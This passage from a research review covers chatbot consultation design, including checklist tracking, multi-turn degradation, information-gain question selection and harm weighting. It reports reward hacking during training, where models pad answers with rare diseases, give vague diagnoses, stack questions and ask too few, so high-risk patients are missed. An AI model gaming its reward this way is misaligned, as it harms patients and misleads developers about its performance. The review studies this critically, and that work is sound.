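The timing of the digression was also lucky. If the patient had asked about the tablets one turn earlier, that topic would have gone on top of item 2, and the system would have discussed medicines while a red flag was still unresolved. It would be safer never to put another topic above an unresolved red flag. The system could promise to come back to the tablets, then repeat its question about breathlessness.

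Suppose the patient writes in turn 7 that the pain has come back. Item 1 has already left the stack. The Topic Manager could create a new topic for the pain, but the program would treat that topic as one the user had raised and might later prune it.

DiagGPT's rule for finishing a topic is also loose. A topic can end when the user no longer wants to discuss it, so a required item can disappear unanswered, and the stack doesn't record that the patient declined. The settlement rules in the previous section are meant to prevent this, but DiagGPT has no equivalent and relies on GPT-4's judgement instead.

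### What the DiagGPT test measured

Cao tested a simplified version of DiagGPT on 20 scenarios, each with a checklist of six items. A language model played the user. Cao also gave the checklists to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, each working from a single prompt. DiagGPT took an average of 7.0 turns to finish, compared with 7.7 for GPT-4 and 9.0 for GPT-3.5. DiagGPT completed as many items as GPT-4. Human raters preferred DiagGPT's conversation to GPT-4's in 15 of the 20 scenarios, a split that would be fairly unlikely if they had no preference.

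DiagGPT's saving in turns is small and doesn't appear in every version of the paper. In an earlier version, GPT-4 took slightly fewer turns, 5.3 against 5.6, and a model that graded the conversations gave it 9.1 out of 10 against DiagGPT's 9.0. Both systems completed every item. The instructions for GPT-4 also limited it to one item per turn, so it could not have finished six items in fewer than six turns, however much information the user volunteered.

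A bigger problem is that the test hardly touched topic management, which is the point of the design. The simulated user had instructions to answer every question, follow the system's guidance and avoid asking new questions "as much as possible", so the system had little need for its topic stack. Cao acknowledges that the numbers measure only the system's basic ability to work through a list, and offers sample conversations as evidence of its flexibility. In one, DiagGPT spends several turns on the severity of a patient's symptoms because the answers are incomplete. In another, it pauses the checklist to answer a question about COVID-19. These examples show that the actions can work, but not how often.

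The scenarios were also very different from most consultations. They included a restaurant, a zoo, a bakery, a barbershop, a bank, a clinic and a hospital. None was a legal consultation, and the closest was a visit to the police. Cao writes that experts have validated the system's performance in legal and other settings, but the paper includes no legal conversation and no figures for one.

The most worrying detail is that the instructions for the medical version of the Chat Agent repeat the order "Never ask user to consult with a medical expert!" several times. In the test, the GPT-4 baseline was given a similar instruction not to suggest other professionals. Developers may add such a line to stop a model from answering every question with "see a doctor". In a real consultation, it would block the right response to a red flag, and a test run under this rule cannot show whether a system recognises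 when to pass a case on.

Cao acknowledges several limits, including the small number of experiments. The medical examples illustrate topic management but do not show that the medical answers are correct. Running several models at each turn costs more than running one and keeps the user waiting longer. The system is less stable than one built on fixed rules, mainly because the Topic Manager sometimes misjudges where the conversation is going. The instructions also need careful adjustment for each new use.

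### Giving the model the whole checklist

GPT-4's performance in that test suggests a simpler design, in which the developer puts the entire checklist in one prompt and the model tracks which items it has covered. This design is easy to build, needs one model call per turn, and lets the user steer the conversation. It already worked well enough in 2023 with six simple items and a cooperative user. It can fail on long forms with branches, as Liu and colleagues found with their hospital questionnaires.

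A more general reason for doubt is that language models often do worse when they receive information in pieces than all at once. The best-known evidence is *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in May 2025. It took tasks with checkable results, such as school mathematics problems, database queries and short programs, and split each instruction into small facts. A simulated user revealed at most one fact per turn. For example, a mathematics problem about the profit on a house became a request to work out a friend's profit, followed in later messages by the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value.

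Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in fragments over several messages than when the model received all of it at the start. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance when all the fragments were in a single message, so splitting up the wording did not cause the drop.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times, which let them separate a loss of ability from a loss of reliability. They measured ability by a model's best runs and reliability by the gap between its best and worst runs. In conversation, the best runs were only about 16% worse, but the gap more than doubled. Good and bad runs of the same task typically differed by about 50 points out of 100. One good answer from such a system is therefore little evidence of what the next person will get.

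Laban and colleagues trace the losses to four habits:

- The models proposed full answers too early and filled the gaps with assumptions.
- They then held on to those early answers after new facts had contradicted them.
- They gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to the middle ones.
- They wrote long replies, which introduced still more assumptions.

In a chest-pain interview, a chatbot might suggest a strained muscle in turn 2 and then attribute every later symptom to the strain.

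These results may not fully apply to guided consultations, because nobody told the models that facts would arrive gradually or instructed them to ask for missing ones. A system that withholds its answer until a checklist is complete avoids answering too early by design. But adding a hint to the prompt that the conversation would probably be incomplete at first improved results by only about 1%, so a line of instructions may be a weak safeguard. The simulated users were also easier than real ones, because they never gave up and had always supplied every fact by the last turn. Laban and colleagues therefore think their results understate the problem.

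### What has changed in newer models

Newer models still lose performance in this way, though somewhat less. Laban's team repeated the test in February 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming tasks. The simulated users did not change their minds, and Laban expected larger losses with users who do.

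*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested five models on the same six kinds of task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored lower in conversation than when given complete instructions, with drops ranging from 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. The older GPT-4o dropped by 0.193. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest drop in conversation, so a developer can't choose a model for consultations from its single-question scores.

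Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies were lowering their performance. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but there were large changes in both directions. On tasks with a right-or-wrong result, about half of the failures became successes (303 of 595), while 15% of the successes became failures (195 of 1,329). Removing the replies helped on tasks that required issuing commands to other software and hurt on tasks that required writing a program. Some of these answers might have changed on a second attempt anyway, but in a smaller check on 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, removing the replies helped considerably more than rerunning the last turn.

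This suggests that keeping a model's earlier guesses in the conversation history is risky in a consultation. Removing the guesses but keeping each question with its answer is safer than deleting all of the model's messages, because a patient's "yes" means nothing without the question before it.

Many consultation systems also look things up, for example in a medical guideline or a statute. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models that searched a collection of documents before every reply. Spreading a question over several turns lowered the quality of the answers by an average of 11.7% when the search used all of the user's messages, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. A message like "It's worse at night" is a poor search query without the earlier messages that show what "it" refers to. Answers to questions spread over several turns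 were still worse than answers to questions asked all at once, even when the system had found every relevant document in both cases.

The losses can be reduced or avoided. One model that Handa and Azad tested, Gemma-4-31B, lost only 0.7 points out of 100 on average, although its results varied more from run to run. Repeating the earlier facts could fully restore performance with search methods that first pick out the names and key terms in a query, and partly restored it with the others. In Laban and colleagues' test, which involved no searching, repeating all earlier facts at every turn improved results by 15 to 20%, but they remained below those for a complete instruction.

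Other work tries to remove the weakness from the model or work around it. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to hold back during the early turns and answer at the end, which raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 44.7% to 71.7% on conversations in which facts arrived piece by piece. The improvement supports the view that answering too soon is a large part of the problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them, and adds a second model that rewrites the user's messages as one explicit instruction.

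Scores also drop in medical tests, but the causes are harder to isolate. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,387 cases from medical board examinations into conversations. Fifteen models scored roughly 13 to 39 points lower when they had to interview a patient than when they had the complete record. Part of that drop must come from the models failing to ask for facts they needed, rather than losing track of facts they had obtained.

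*ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) tested five models on real follow-up questions from an internet forum where doctors answer the public. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 16.2 points lower by the third. Depending on the model, a wrong answer was 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely after an earlier wrong answer. Early mistakes may have misled the models, but some threads are also harder than others, and a hard thread would produce several wrong answers even if none affected the next.

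### Letting program code hold the flow

If a model can't reliably keep track of where it is in a conversation, ordinary program code can do so instead, and the model only interprets what the user writes. A well-documented example is CALM, a design from Rasa, which makes software for building chatbots. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes how a language model translates the conversation into commands in a small formal language, and code carries out those commands predictably.

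The developer first writes flows, each of which sets out the steps of one task, the facts to collect and the rules for what comes next. When a message arrives, the program sends the model the conversation, the facts collected so far and the relevant flows. The model responds with commands, such as continuing the current flow, starting another or handling a correction, and code then determines the next step.

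CALM also has a stack. According to Rasa's documentation, a newly started flow goes on top, and the top flow is always the active one. The model decides less in CALM than in DiagGPT. DiagGPT's Topic Manager can create a new topic and mark any checklist item finished, while Rasa says that CALM's commands can use only flows that already exist. The developer's code can also keep an item open until its settlement rule is met.

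In the case of the tenant who mistakes court papers for a landlord's notice, the model would have to recognise from the photograph that the papers come from a court, and report the correction. A rule in the code would then raise questions about the hearing date and the reply deadline and put them ahead of the rent, so the model would not have to reorder the questions itself. The same approach could keep a digression from displacing an unresolved red flag, because the code would check for one before starting any other flow.

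This design also lets developers trace an error to a particular rule or command. Rasa states that CALM suits small models of around eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which reduces cost and delay. DiagGPT, by contrast, needed several calls to GPT-4 at every turn.

The drawback is that someone has to anticipate the conversation. *ADL* (2025), which presents a rival language for building chatbots, notes that CALM requires explicit definitions of every flow, reply and conversation state. Its example is a banking assistant that transfers money and blocks cards. Customers want a limited number of things from such an assistant, but patients can bring up almost anything, so a medical system would need a general flow for unexpected questions as well as its checklist. The code also cannot correct the model's misreadings. If a patient answers "not really" to a question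 about thoughts of self-harm and the model translates this as "no", the program will move on to the next question.

The evidence for flows held in code is still limited for consultations. Bocklisch and colleagues found that CALM took less effort to develop than the older method, in which a program sorts each message into one of a fixed set of intentions, and that it handled complicated conversations that the older method could not. They worked at Rasa, and the older method is a weaker baseline than a modern model with the whole checklist in its prompt. The closest medical evidence comes from the hybrid system of Liu and colleagues, which has been tested only on simulated patients.

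### Updating a record after every answer

A stack or a flow tracks where the system is in the conversation, but the system also has to store the answers. It usually does this in a structured record that a model or a program updates after every message. Google's AMIE, for example, keeps such a record alongside its five phases. If the patient names a tablet while the system is asking about pain, the system can list it under current medicines and won't ask for it again.

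The record has to store the status of each fact as well as its value. A careless summary might reduce "I had a heart scan", "I'm supposed to have a heart scan" and "I never had a heart scan" to "heart scan". In *Proactive Knowledge Inquiry in Doctor-Patient Dialogue*, Pan, Liu and You (2026) use stateful extraction, which labels every fact with its status. The labels distinguish current results from historical ones, recommended tests from completed ones, and denials from things not yet established. A fact that someone has mentioned but not confirmed is labelled "pending verification". Each entry also records the time it refers to, the speaker, the supporting words and a confidence score.

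Applied to the chest-pain conversation, the record might look like this after turn 5:

| Field | Value | State | Patient's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain now | No | Negated | "Not right now" |
| Earlier pain | Mild, this morning | Confirmed | "It was mild this morning" |
| Shortness of breath | No | Negated | "I wasn't breathless" |
| Current medicine | Name and dose, since Monday | Confirmed | The replies in turns 4 and 5 |
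| Site and spread | None yet | Unknown | None yet |

The medicine would have been pending verification after turn 4, when the patient mentioned new tablets without naming them. If the pain returned in turn 7, the system would add a new entry under "pain now" with its own time and keep the earlier "no", which would still be true of the earlier moment. If two entries about the same moment contradicted each other, the system would have the wording of both and could ask which was right.

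After each message, the system that Pan and colleagues propose compares this record with a target record for the situation. It classifies each difference as a type of gap, such as missing information or an unresolved risk, and uses the gaps to guide what it does next. An unanswered item remains a gap wherever the conversation goes, so the system doesn't need a stack to return to it after a digression. It still needs a rule for when to answer the user's question and when to continue with its own.

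Pan and colleagues also assign weights to the states, giving 1.0 to a confirmed finding, 0.5 to a historical one, 0.2 to an unconfirmed mention and 0 to an unknown. They describe these numbers as engineering choices rather than clinical truths. Their published formula has no weight for a denial, although most of the useful answers about red flags in the chest-pain conversation were denials. Anyone who adopted the scheme would have to add one.

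In ten scripted conversations between doctors and patients, four of them about chest discomfort, the full system captured 150 of 180 target facts (83.3%), while a system that asked questions from fixed templates captured 77.8%. The full system identified 48 of the 60 critical risks, and the template system identified 42. Of the full system's prompts, 15.8% were redundant or of little clinical value, compared with 28.4% of the template system's.

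These differences amount to ten facts and six risks across ten conversations. Pan and colleagues give no margins of error and present the work only as a pilot. The full system also searched medical knowledge and chose its questions differently from the template system, so the comparison can't show how much the record alone contributed. The full system still missed one critical risk in five.

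## Choosing the next question

At most points in a consultation, several items are still unanswered, and the system has to choose which to ask about next. It can follow the order of the checklist, work out which question would best distinguish between the remaining explanations, or let a language model choose, with or without special training.

Asking questions in a fixed order is predictable and takes little computation, but it ignores what the answers have already made likely or unlikely. In Gui and colleagues' psychiatric interviews, a fixed form recovered fewer facts than a model that chose each question to suit the conversation, though that model also had a running list of the facts still missing.

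A model without special training often chooses its questions badly. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, took 181 cases that a model had diagnosed correctly from the complete record, hid everything except the opening description, and let the model request one fact at a time. After three requests, it gave the right diagnosis in 33.1% of cases. Ling then showed the model the whole case without the diagnosis and had it rank the facts by usefulness. Given the top three facts from that ranking, it was right in 73.5% of cases. With twelve facts instead of three, the gap narrowed to 52.5% against 77.3%.

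The comparison favours hindsight, because a model given the whole case has been shown which findings turned out to be abnormal. But some requests were poor for reasons other than a lack of hindsight. A quarter repeated a known fact, and another 16% matched nothing in the case. Giving the model a menu of possible requests didn't improve its accuracy. When Ling added the most useful missing fact to cases the model was getting wrong, the model corrected its diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than when Ling added a different fact from the same case. Ling's main text names GPT-5.5 as the model behind the main results, while the appendix names DeepSeek V3.2. On a smaller set of 59 cases, all four models tested showed the gap.

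### Entropy and information gain

To calculate which question is best, a system needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy. If the possible explanations have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy here is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. The information gain of a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability.

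An invented patient with chest pain has a 60% probability of muscle strain, 37% of reflux and 3% of a heart attack. The entropy of these probabilities is 0.44 + 0.53 + 0.15 = 1.12 bits. The system is choosing between two questions.

| | "Is it worse after eating?" | "Does it spread to your arm, with sweating?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" if muscle strain | 10% | 2% |
| "Yes" if reflux | 80% | 2% |
| "Yes" if heart attack | 10% | 60% |
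| Overall chance of "yes" | 35.9% | 3.7% |
| Entropy after "yes" | 0.72 bits | 1.50 bits |
| Entropy after "no" | 0.76 bits | 1.04 bits |
| **Information gain** | **0.38 bits** | **0.06 bits** |
| Heart attack after "yes" | 0.8% | 48% |
| Heart attack after "no" | 4.2% | 1.2% |

Of 1,000 such patients, 60 with a strain, 296 with reflux and 3 with a heart attack would say yes to the question about eating. Reflux would then account for 296 of 359, or 82%, which removes most of the uncertainty. About 37 patients would say yes to the question about the arm, and 18 of them would be having a heart attack.

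The question about eating has six times the information gain of the other question. Yet a "yes" to the other question raises the chance of a heart attack from 3% to 48%, and no doctor would leave it until later. It scores badly partly because a "yes" is rare, and partly because a "yes" makes the system less certain, leaving three serious explanations where there had been two. The formula gives each bit of information the same value, whether it helps tell a strain from reflux or find a heart attack.

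### Weighting questions by harm

One fix is to measure how much harm a question can prevent. Suppose that sending home someone who is having a heart attack counts as 100 points of harm, and a needless trip to the emergency department counts as 5. If the patient has a 3% chance of a heart attack before the system asks anything, sending them home causes 3 points of harm on average (3% of 100) and sending them to hospital causes 4.85 (97% of 5), so the system would advise staying at home.

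The question about eating can't change that advice. Even after a "no", the harm is 4.2 points for staying at home and 4.8 for going to hospital, so asking it prevents no harm. A "yes" about the arm does change the advice, and the average harm falls from 3 points to 1.3, so the ranking of the two questions has reversed.

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, build three invented medical tasks on this principle. A table gives the value of every action for every true condition, and each question subtracts 0.03 points. Because the probabilities are known, a program can compute the best sequence of questions. That sequence continues only while the next answer is worth more than the points lost by asking.

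Outside a simulation, somebody has to choose the weights, and the results can be sensitive to them. If a needless trip counted as 4 points in the example, a "no" to the question about eating would send the patient to hospital, so the question would no longer be worthless. Murphy and Saenz describe their values as design choices and don't claim that they reflect real clinical outcomes.

The other fix is to handle dangerous conditions separately, without ranking their questions by information gain. The chest-pain checklist does this by putting its red-flag items first, and Babylon's fixed rules did much the same. This approach doesn't use probabilities, so it still works when the model's estimates are wrong. But one red-flag question is not enough, because in the example 12 of the 30 people with a heart attack would answer "no" to the question about the arm and sweating. A sensible design asks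 all the red-flag questions first and uses information gain to order the rest.

### Getting the probabilities from a language model

The example started with exact numbers, but in a real consultation a language model usually has to supply the possible explanations, the probability of each, and the chance that each would lead to a given answer.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, present a general method for doing this, which repeats five steps:

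1. The model proposes a varied batch of explanations. A check removes any that contradict an earlier answer, and the rest count as equally likely.
2. The model proposes several multiple-choice questions.
3. For each pairing of a question with an explanation, the program reads off the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, and from these it calculates each question's information gain.
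4. The system asks the question with the highest gain.
5. It adds the answer to the history and starts again.

Step 3 uses an equivalent form of the formula, which takes the uncertainty about the answer and subtracts how uncertain the answer would still be if the explanation were known. For the question about eating, that is 0.94 − 0.56 = 0.38 bits. The subtraction matters because some questions have unpredictable answers that reveal nothing. In a guessing game about celebrities, nobody can predict whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, and knowing who the person is would not help.

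Choudhury and colleagues tested the method with six models on the game 20 Questions, using 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things as targets. It raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with prompting the model to ask good questions. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 45% to 93% on animals and from 34% to 64% on things. A simpler rule, which picks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, reached 83% on animals and 40% on things.

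The same experiments show that a model's raw beliefs are unreliable. Models put nearly all their confidence in a few candidates and kept proposing candidates that earlier answers had ruled out. Without the filtering in step 1, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%, lower than with no calculation. When GPT-4o used its own judgement to pick the most informative of the same candidate questions, its success rate was 70%.

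Choudhury and colleagues did not test the method on medical cases, where one part of it would have to change. The method treats all surviving explanations as equally likely, which is reasonable in a guessing game but would put the invented patient's chance of a heart attack at one in three. The question about the arm would then gain 0.33 bits, almost as much as the 0.36 for the question about eating. This would help the safer question here, but only by ignoring that heart attacks are much rarer than strains.

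### MedClarify

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) adapts information gain to diagnosis. At each turn, a model lists five possible diagnoses, each with a confidence score between 0.1 and 1. It then writes several questions. One checks for conditions not yet on the list, and each of the others is meant to find evidence against the leading diagnosis and for one of the alternatives. For every question, the model writes one new list of diagnoses assuming the answer is "yes" and another assuming it is "no".

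The system scores each question on three criteria. Information gain has a weight of 0.5. The second criterion, weighted 0.35, is how much the diagnoses after a "yes" differ from those after a "no", judged by their chapters in the International Classification of Diseases. This keeps the system from using a turn to distinguish two kinds of pneumonia while other organs are still in question. The third, weighted 0.15, rewards keeping a broad range of diagnoses open. After the patient replies, the system updates its earlier probabilities by Bayes' rule instead of starting over each turn.

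Wong and colleagues tested MedClarify on 469 cases in which it saw only the patient's basic details and main symptom, with a language model playing the patient. It was right 26.9 percentage points more often than a model that answered at once, though most of that gain came from asking any questions at all. MedClarify was right 5.7 points more often than the same model asking follow-up questions without the calculation, and it needed 9.0 questions instead of 9.8. With the stronger GPT-5.1, accuracy on one of the three collections of cases rose only from 48.1% to 50.4%.

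A patient at home would not get some of this improvement, because the simulated patient had the complete case, including laboratory and scan results. In a separate test on cases from one journal, MedClarify beat ordinary follow-up questions by 22.8 points when the hidden facts were scan results.

MedClarify's confidence scores were also better calibrated. A system is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 for ordinary follow-up questions and 0.16 for MedClarify. This is a clear improvement, but an error of 16 points is still large when a decision depends on whether the probability of a heart attack is 3% or 1%. Wong and colleagues also present the faster fall in entropy as a sign that the system is learning effectively. But Ling reports that in those cases entropy did not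 consistently track whether the model was moving towards the right diagnosis, and a large shift in the probabilities could go the wrong way.

The formula gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, however unlikely one of them is, and this flaw matters in emergencies. For the invented patient, the question about the arm and sweating would score 1.12 − (1.50 + 1.04) ÷ 2, or about −0.15 bits, as if asking it were worse than not asking. The other two parts of the score might offset this, but neither accounts for how dangerous a condition is.

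In the paper's own example, a 50-year-old man has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. After ten questions, MedClarify correctly diagnoses acute pancreatitis, while the ordinary version, also after ten, wrongly settles on a heart problem. MedClarify succeeds at the diagnostic exercise, but both conditions need a hospital, and in a real consultation a red-flag rule would have sent him there before most of those questions.

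### InfoGatherer

Medical and legal texts rarely give exact probabilities. If a textbook lists reflux or an ulcer as a possible cause of pain after meals, a system that must give each one a probability has to make up the numbers. *InfoGatherer* (2026) presents a system that avoids this by using Dempster–Shafer theory, which can assign belief to a group of explanations as well as to a single one. The system can assign 60% of its belief to "reflux or ulcer", without dividing it between the two, and the other 40% to "any of the possibilities". When two sources contradict each other, it also assigns the conflicting share to "any of the possibilities".

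InfoGatherer retrieves documents related to the user's problem and has a model turn them into a network that links each possible explanation to facts the user could report. It first favors questions that would shift belief from large groups of explanations to smaller ones. Once little belief remains in large groups, it favors questions that distinguish between individual explanations.

The test used 1,273 questions from medical licensing exams and 211 from American bar exams. Each question was cut down to a vague opening, and a simulated client had the missing facts.

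| Method, with gpt-5-nano | Medical: correct | Medical: turns | Legal: correct | Legal: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides when to ask and when to answer | 41.6% | 2.1 | 17.1% | 2.6 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts, which plans questions ahead | 63.8% | 7.6 | 32.8% | 4.9 |
| InfoGatherer with ordinary probabilities | 67.5% | 8.3 | 61.3% | 6.2 |
| InfoGatherer | 69.3% | 7.4 | 66.5% | 5.9 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in how they represent belief. Grouped belief adds 1.8 points in medicine and 5.2 in law. *InfoGatherer* suggests that small factual distinctions often decide the answer in law. InfoGatherer's much larger lead over Uncertainty of Thoughts in law depends on the model. With Qwen3 32B, Uncertainty of Thoughts scored 60.8% on the legal questions, only 3.5 points behind InfoGatherer.

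The evidence for relying on retrieved documents is mixed. When the model wrote its own reference text instead, legal accuracy fell to 64.1% and conversations grew longer, but medical accuracy rose to 74.6%. The exam questions also represent consultations imperfectly, because the system knows the answer options from the start and some questions barely depend on the client. The answer to one published example is the normal pressures in the right side of the heart, which come from a textbook rather than from anything a patient could report.

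### Questions that only confirm the first guess

Anchoring is the habit of holding on to an early explanation and interpreting later facts to fit it. In an interview, it also affects which facts come to light. If a chatbot's first explanation is reflux, it may ask about a sour taste, then lying down, then spicy food. Each "yes" makes reflux look more certain, but the patient may have both reflux and a heart attack, and none of these questions checks for a heart attack. Laban and colleagues found the same pattern in models that proposed an answer too early and then kept it.

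One remedy is to ask questions that could count against the leading diagnosis, as MedClarify does. Another is to have a separate part of the system challenge the diagnosis. MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from 2025, has a role called Dr. Challenger that looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.

Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, measured what such a role contributes, though on faulty machines rather than patients or clients. Their system first holds an ordinary interview and reaches a diagnosis. A second process then builds its own list of causes and reviews the answers. A third process takes the leading cause and looks for an observation that would weaken it. If the first two disagree, the third looks for a question that would distinguish between their explanations. If they agree, it still looks for a rival cause that hasn't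 been properly tested.

The running example is a water pump that sometimes fails to start. One process attributes the failure to the pressure switch and the other to a worn starting capacitor. The system asks whether the motor is silent or hums when it fails to start. A hum means power is reaching the motor, which makes the switch a less likely cause. It doesn't prove that the capacitor is at fault, so the system continues to consider other causes.

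On 100 cases from repair forums, with answers from a simulated user, the system scored 79.2 out of 100, where full marks required the right part and the right fault. The next best method, a model that reasoned and asked questions without these extra processes, scored 72.8. The margins of error overlap, but the system also led by 6 to 8 points when Marozzo and Liò repeated the comparison with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Without the process that looks for contrary evidence, the score fell to 74.0. The extra care takes time, as the system asked 5.2 questions on average, compared with 3.7. The system also didn't always choose the best cause from its own lists, and perfect choices would have scored 89.2.

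Users can also anchor the system with their own theories. A patient may open with "I think it's my gallbladder", and a tenant may be sure that the landlord's notice is invalid. Marozzo and Liò added a plausible but wrong guess to ten cases. The average score fell from 80 to 76, and in two cases the system adopted the user's mistake. The system's rule is to list a user's theory as one more possible cause and to require evidence before accepting it. Ten cases are too few to show how much protection the rule gives, but a consultation system could easily adopt it by storing the patient's theory separately from the symptoms.

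A chatbot can also check at the end of an interview whether it has enough facts. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) proposes REFINE, in which one model collects facts, another suggests a diagnosis, and a verifier checks whether the facts fully support it. If they don't, the interview resumes. Ling later tested REFINE on 200 cases and found that, compared with free questioning, it raised diagnostic accuracy by 14.5 points and the share of relevant information collected by 17.9 points.

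### Training a model to ask

These methods all leave the model unchanged and add calculations around it, which require many extra model calls at every turn. The alternative is to train the model to ask good questions without this help. The programs built from 2018 onward used reinforcement learning to learn which symptom to ask about next, but they chose from a fixed list and covered few diseases. Since 2025, researchers have trained language models that write their own questions.

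*ALFA* (2025) breaks the quality of a clinical question into six attributes, such as clarity and relevance to the diagnosis. One model uses real medical posts to write versions of a question that are better or worse on one attribute at a time, and a second model learns to prefer the better ones. This avoids the need for private clinical records, which seldom show which questions were good. But the second model learns what makes a question good in isolation, so it may still ask a clear, relevant question at the wrong time.

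Reinforcement learning can take the whole conversation into account. The training in *Doctor-R1* (2025) used 100,000 simulated conversations. One copy of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, plays the doctor, another plays the patient, and a third grades every turn on five criteria, so all three have the same gaps in medical knowledge.

The central choice in training is what to reward. The simplest option is to reward a correct final diagnosis, but that doesn't show which questions helped. *ProMed* (2025) rewards each question according to how much the facts it uncovers contribute to the diagnosis. *PCQC* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also trains the doctor model on questions it never asks. At each turn, the doctor model drafts four questions. A simulated patient with access to the complete case answers all of them, but only one becomes part of the conversation. A separate model then estimates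 how much each answer would raise the probability of the correct diagnosis, and the doctor model learns from the resulting ranking.

This method averaged 63.1% accuracy over four sets of cases, compared with 58.7% for training on the final diagnosis alone, and asked 1.5 questions per case instead of 2.3. On one of the four sets, it brought practically no gain. The interviews could be this short because the cases came with answer options. A model that has learned to stop after one or two questions would take a poor history from a real patient, who offers no list of options and may have a red-flag symptom they haven't mentioned.

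### How models game the reward

A model in training learns whatever earns the reward, which may not be what its developers wanted. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models added rare diseases to their answers in every case, since these could occasionally match, and gave diagnoses so vague that the grader accepted them for many conditions. The researchers then penalized answers that contradicted the facts of the case or fitted most of a list of similar but wrong diagnoses equally well.

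Training can also distort how a model asks questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that models learned to stack several questions in one message and to offer ready-made options, because the grading model scored both highly. Training over several turns with a simulated patient did not prevent this. Both can be useful in moderation, but a patient who gets four questions at once may answer only the last.

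The most serious distortion is asking too few questions. Murphy and Saenz trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, on simulated emergencies in which the best strategy takes about 3.9 questions per case. The reward was the value of the final decision minus a small penalty for each question. Over training, the model went from asking 2.5 questions per case to 1.8. Its average score rose from 0.251 to 0.285, but its score on high-risk patients fell from 0.160 to 0.098. In one emergency with abdominal pain, the best strategy is to check four findings and then start emergency treatment. The trained model's most common response was to ask one question and admit the patient to an ordinary bed.

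Only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, so the size of that fall means little. A second task, about repeat prescriptions, showed the same pattern with seven high-risk cases. The model had first learned careful questioning from examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its average score from 0.318 to 0.431 but cut its score on the high-risk cases from 0.195 to 0.032. Most patients are not in danger, so a model can raise its average score by asking them fewer questions, even if it then misses the few who are in danger.

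Adding a reward for information gain raised the average score in the emergency task to 0.313, and the model found near-ideal strategies for many more patients of moderate risk. It still asked only 2.1 questions. The size of the reward also needs tuning for each task. In a third task, on doses of blood thinners, the ideal was about 2.8 questions. With a small reward, the model asked 1.2. A reward about seven times as large raised this to 4.1 and lowered the model's overall score.

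Murphy and Saenz also tried using reinforcement learning to correct a model whose training examples had included too few high-risk patients, but it did not work reliably. This is a strong reason for developers to keep red-flag questions in program code, where training cannot remove them, and to check a trained model's results on dangerous cases separately from its average.

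## Deciding when enough is known

A system can finish its checklist and still lack information it needs. "Unknown" and "declined" count as answers to most items, so a tenant can complete the whole eviction checklist without ever saying when the landlord's notice arrived. The system then can't work out whether the notice gave the tenant enough time. In other cases, the system has enough information before the checklist is finished. If a patient has strong chest pain now and is sweating and short of breath, two of the ten items are enough for the system to send for an ambulance.

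Whether the facts are sufficient therefore depends on the answer the system has to give. Huang and colleagues define the facts as sufficient when every situation that fits what the user has said so far leads to the same answer. The tenant's missing date doesn't matter if the notice is invalid whenever it arrived, perhaps because the landlord left out something the law requires.

The definition also explains why no fixed number of questions suits everyone. Suppose a player in a guessing game knows that the animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If the first answer is that it has gills, it must be the shark, and the player can stop. If the animal is the turtle, the player may need three answers: it has no gills, which rules out the shark; it lays eggs, which rules out the dolphin; and it has no feathers, which rules out the penguin.

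### Answer, ask or defer

At each turn the system can answer, ask another question, or defer, which means passing the case to a qualified person. In many studies, a model can only answer or abstain. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, object that "abstain" covers both cases where another fact from the patient might resolve the doubt and cases that need a clinician whatever the patient says next.

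The previous section used the harm of a wrong decision to choose between questions. The same reasoning can determine whether to ask at all. Suppose the system has a 10% chance of being wrong if it answers now and a 6% chance if it asks one more question first. Asking carries a penalty of 1 point for the user's time and patience, and deferring to a professional carries a penalty of 4.5 points for the professional's time and the user's wait.

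| | An error costs 50 | An error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 10% × 50 = 5 | 10% × 100 = 10 |
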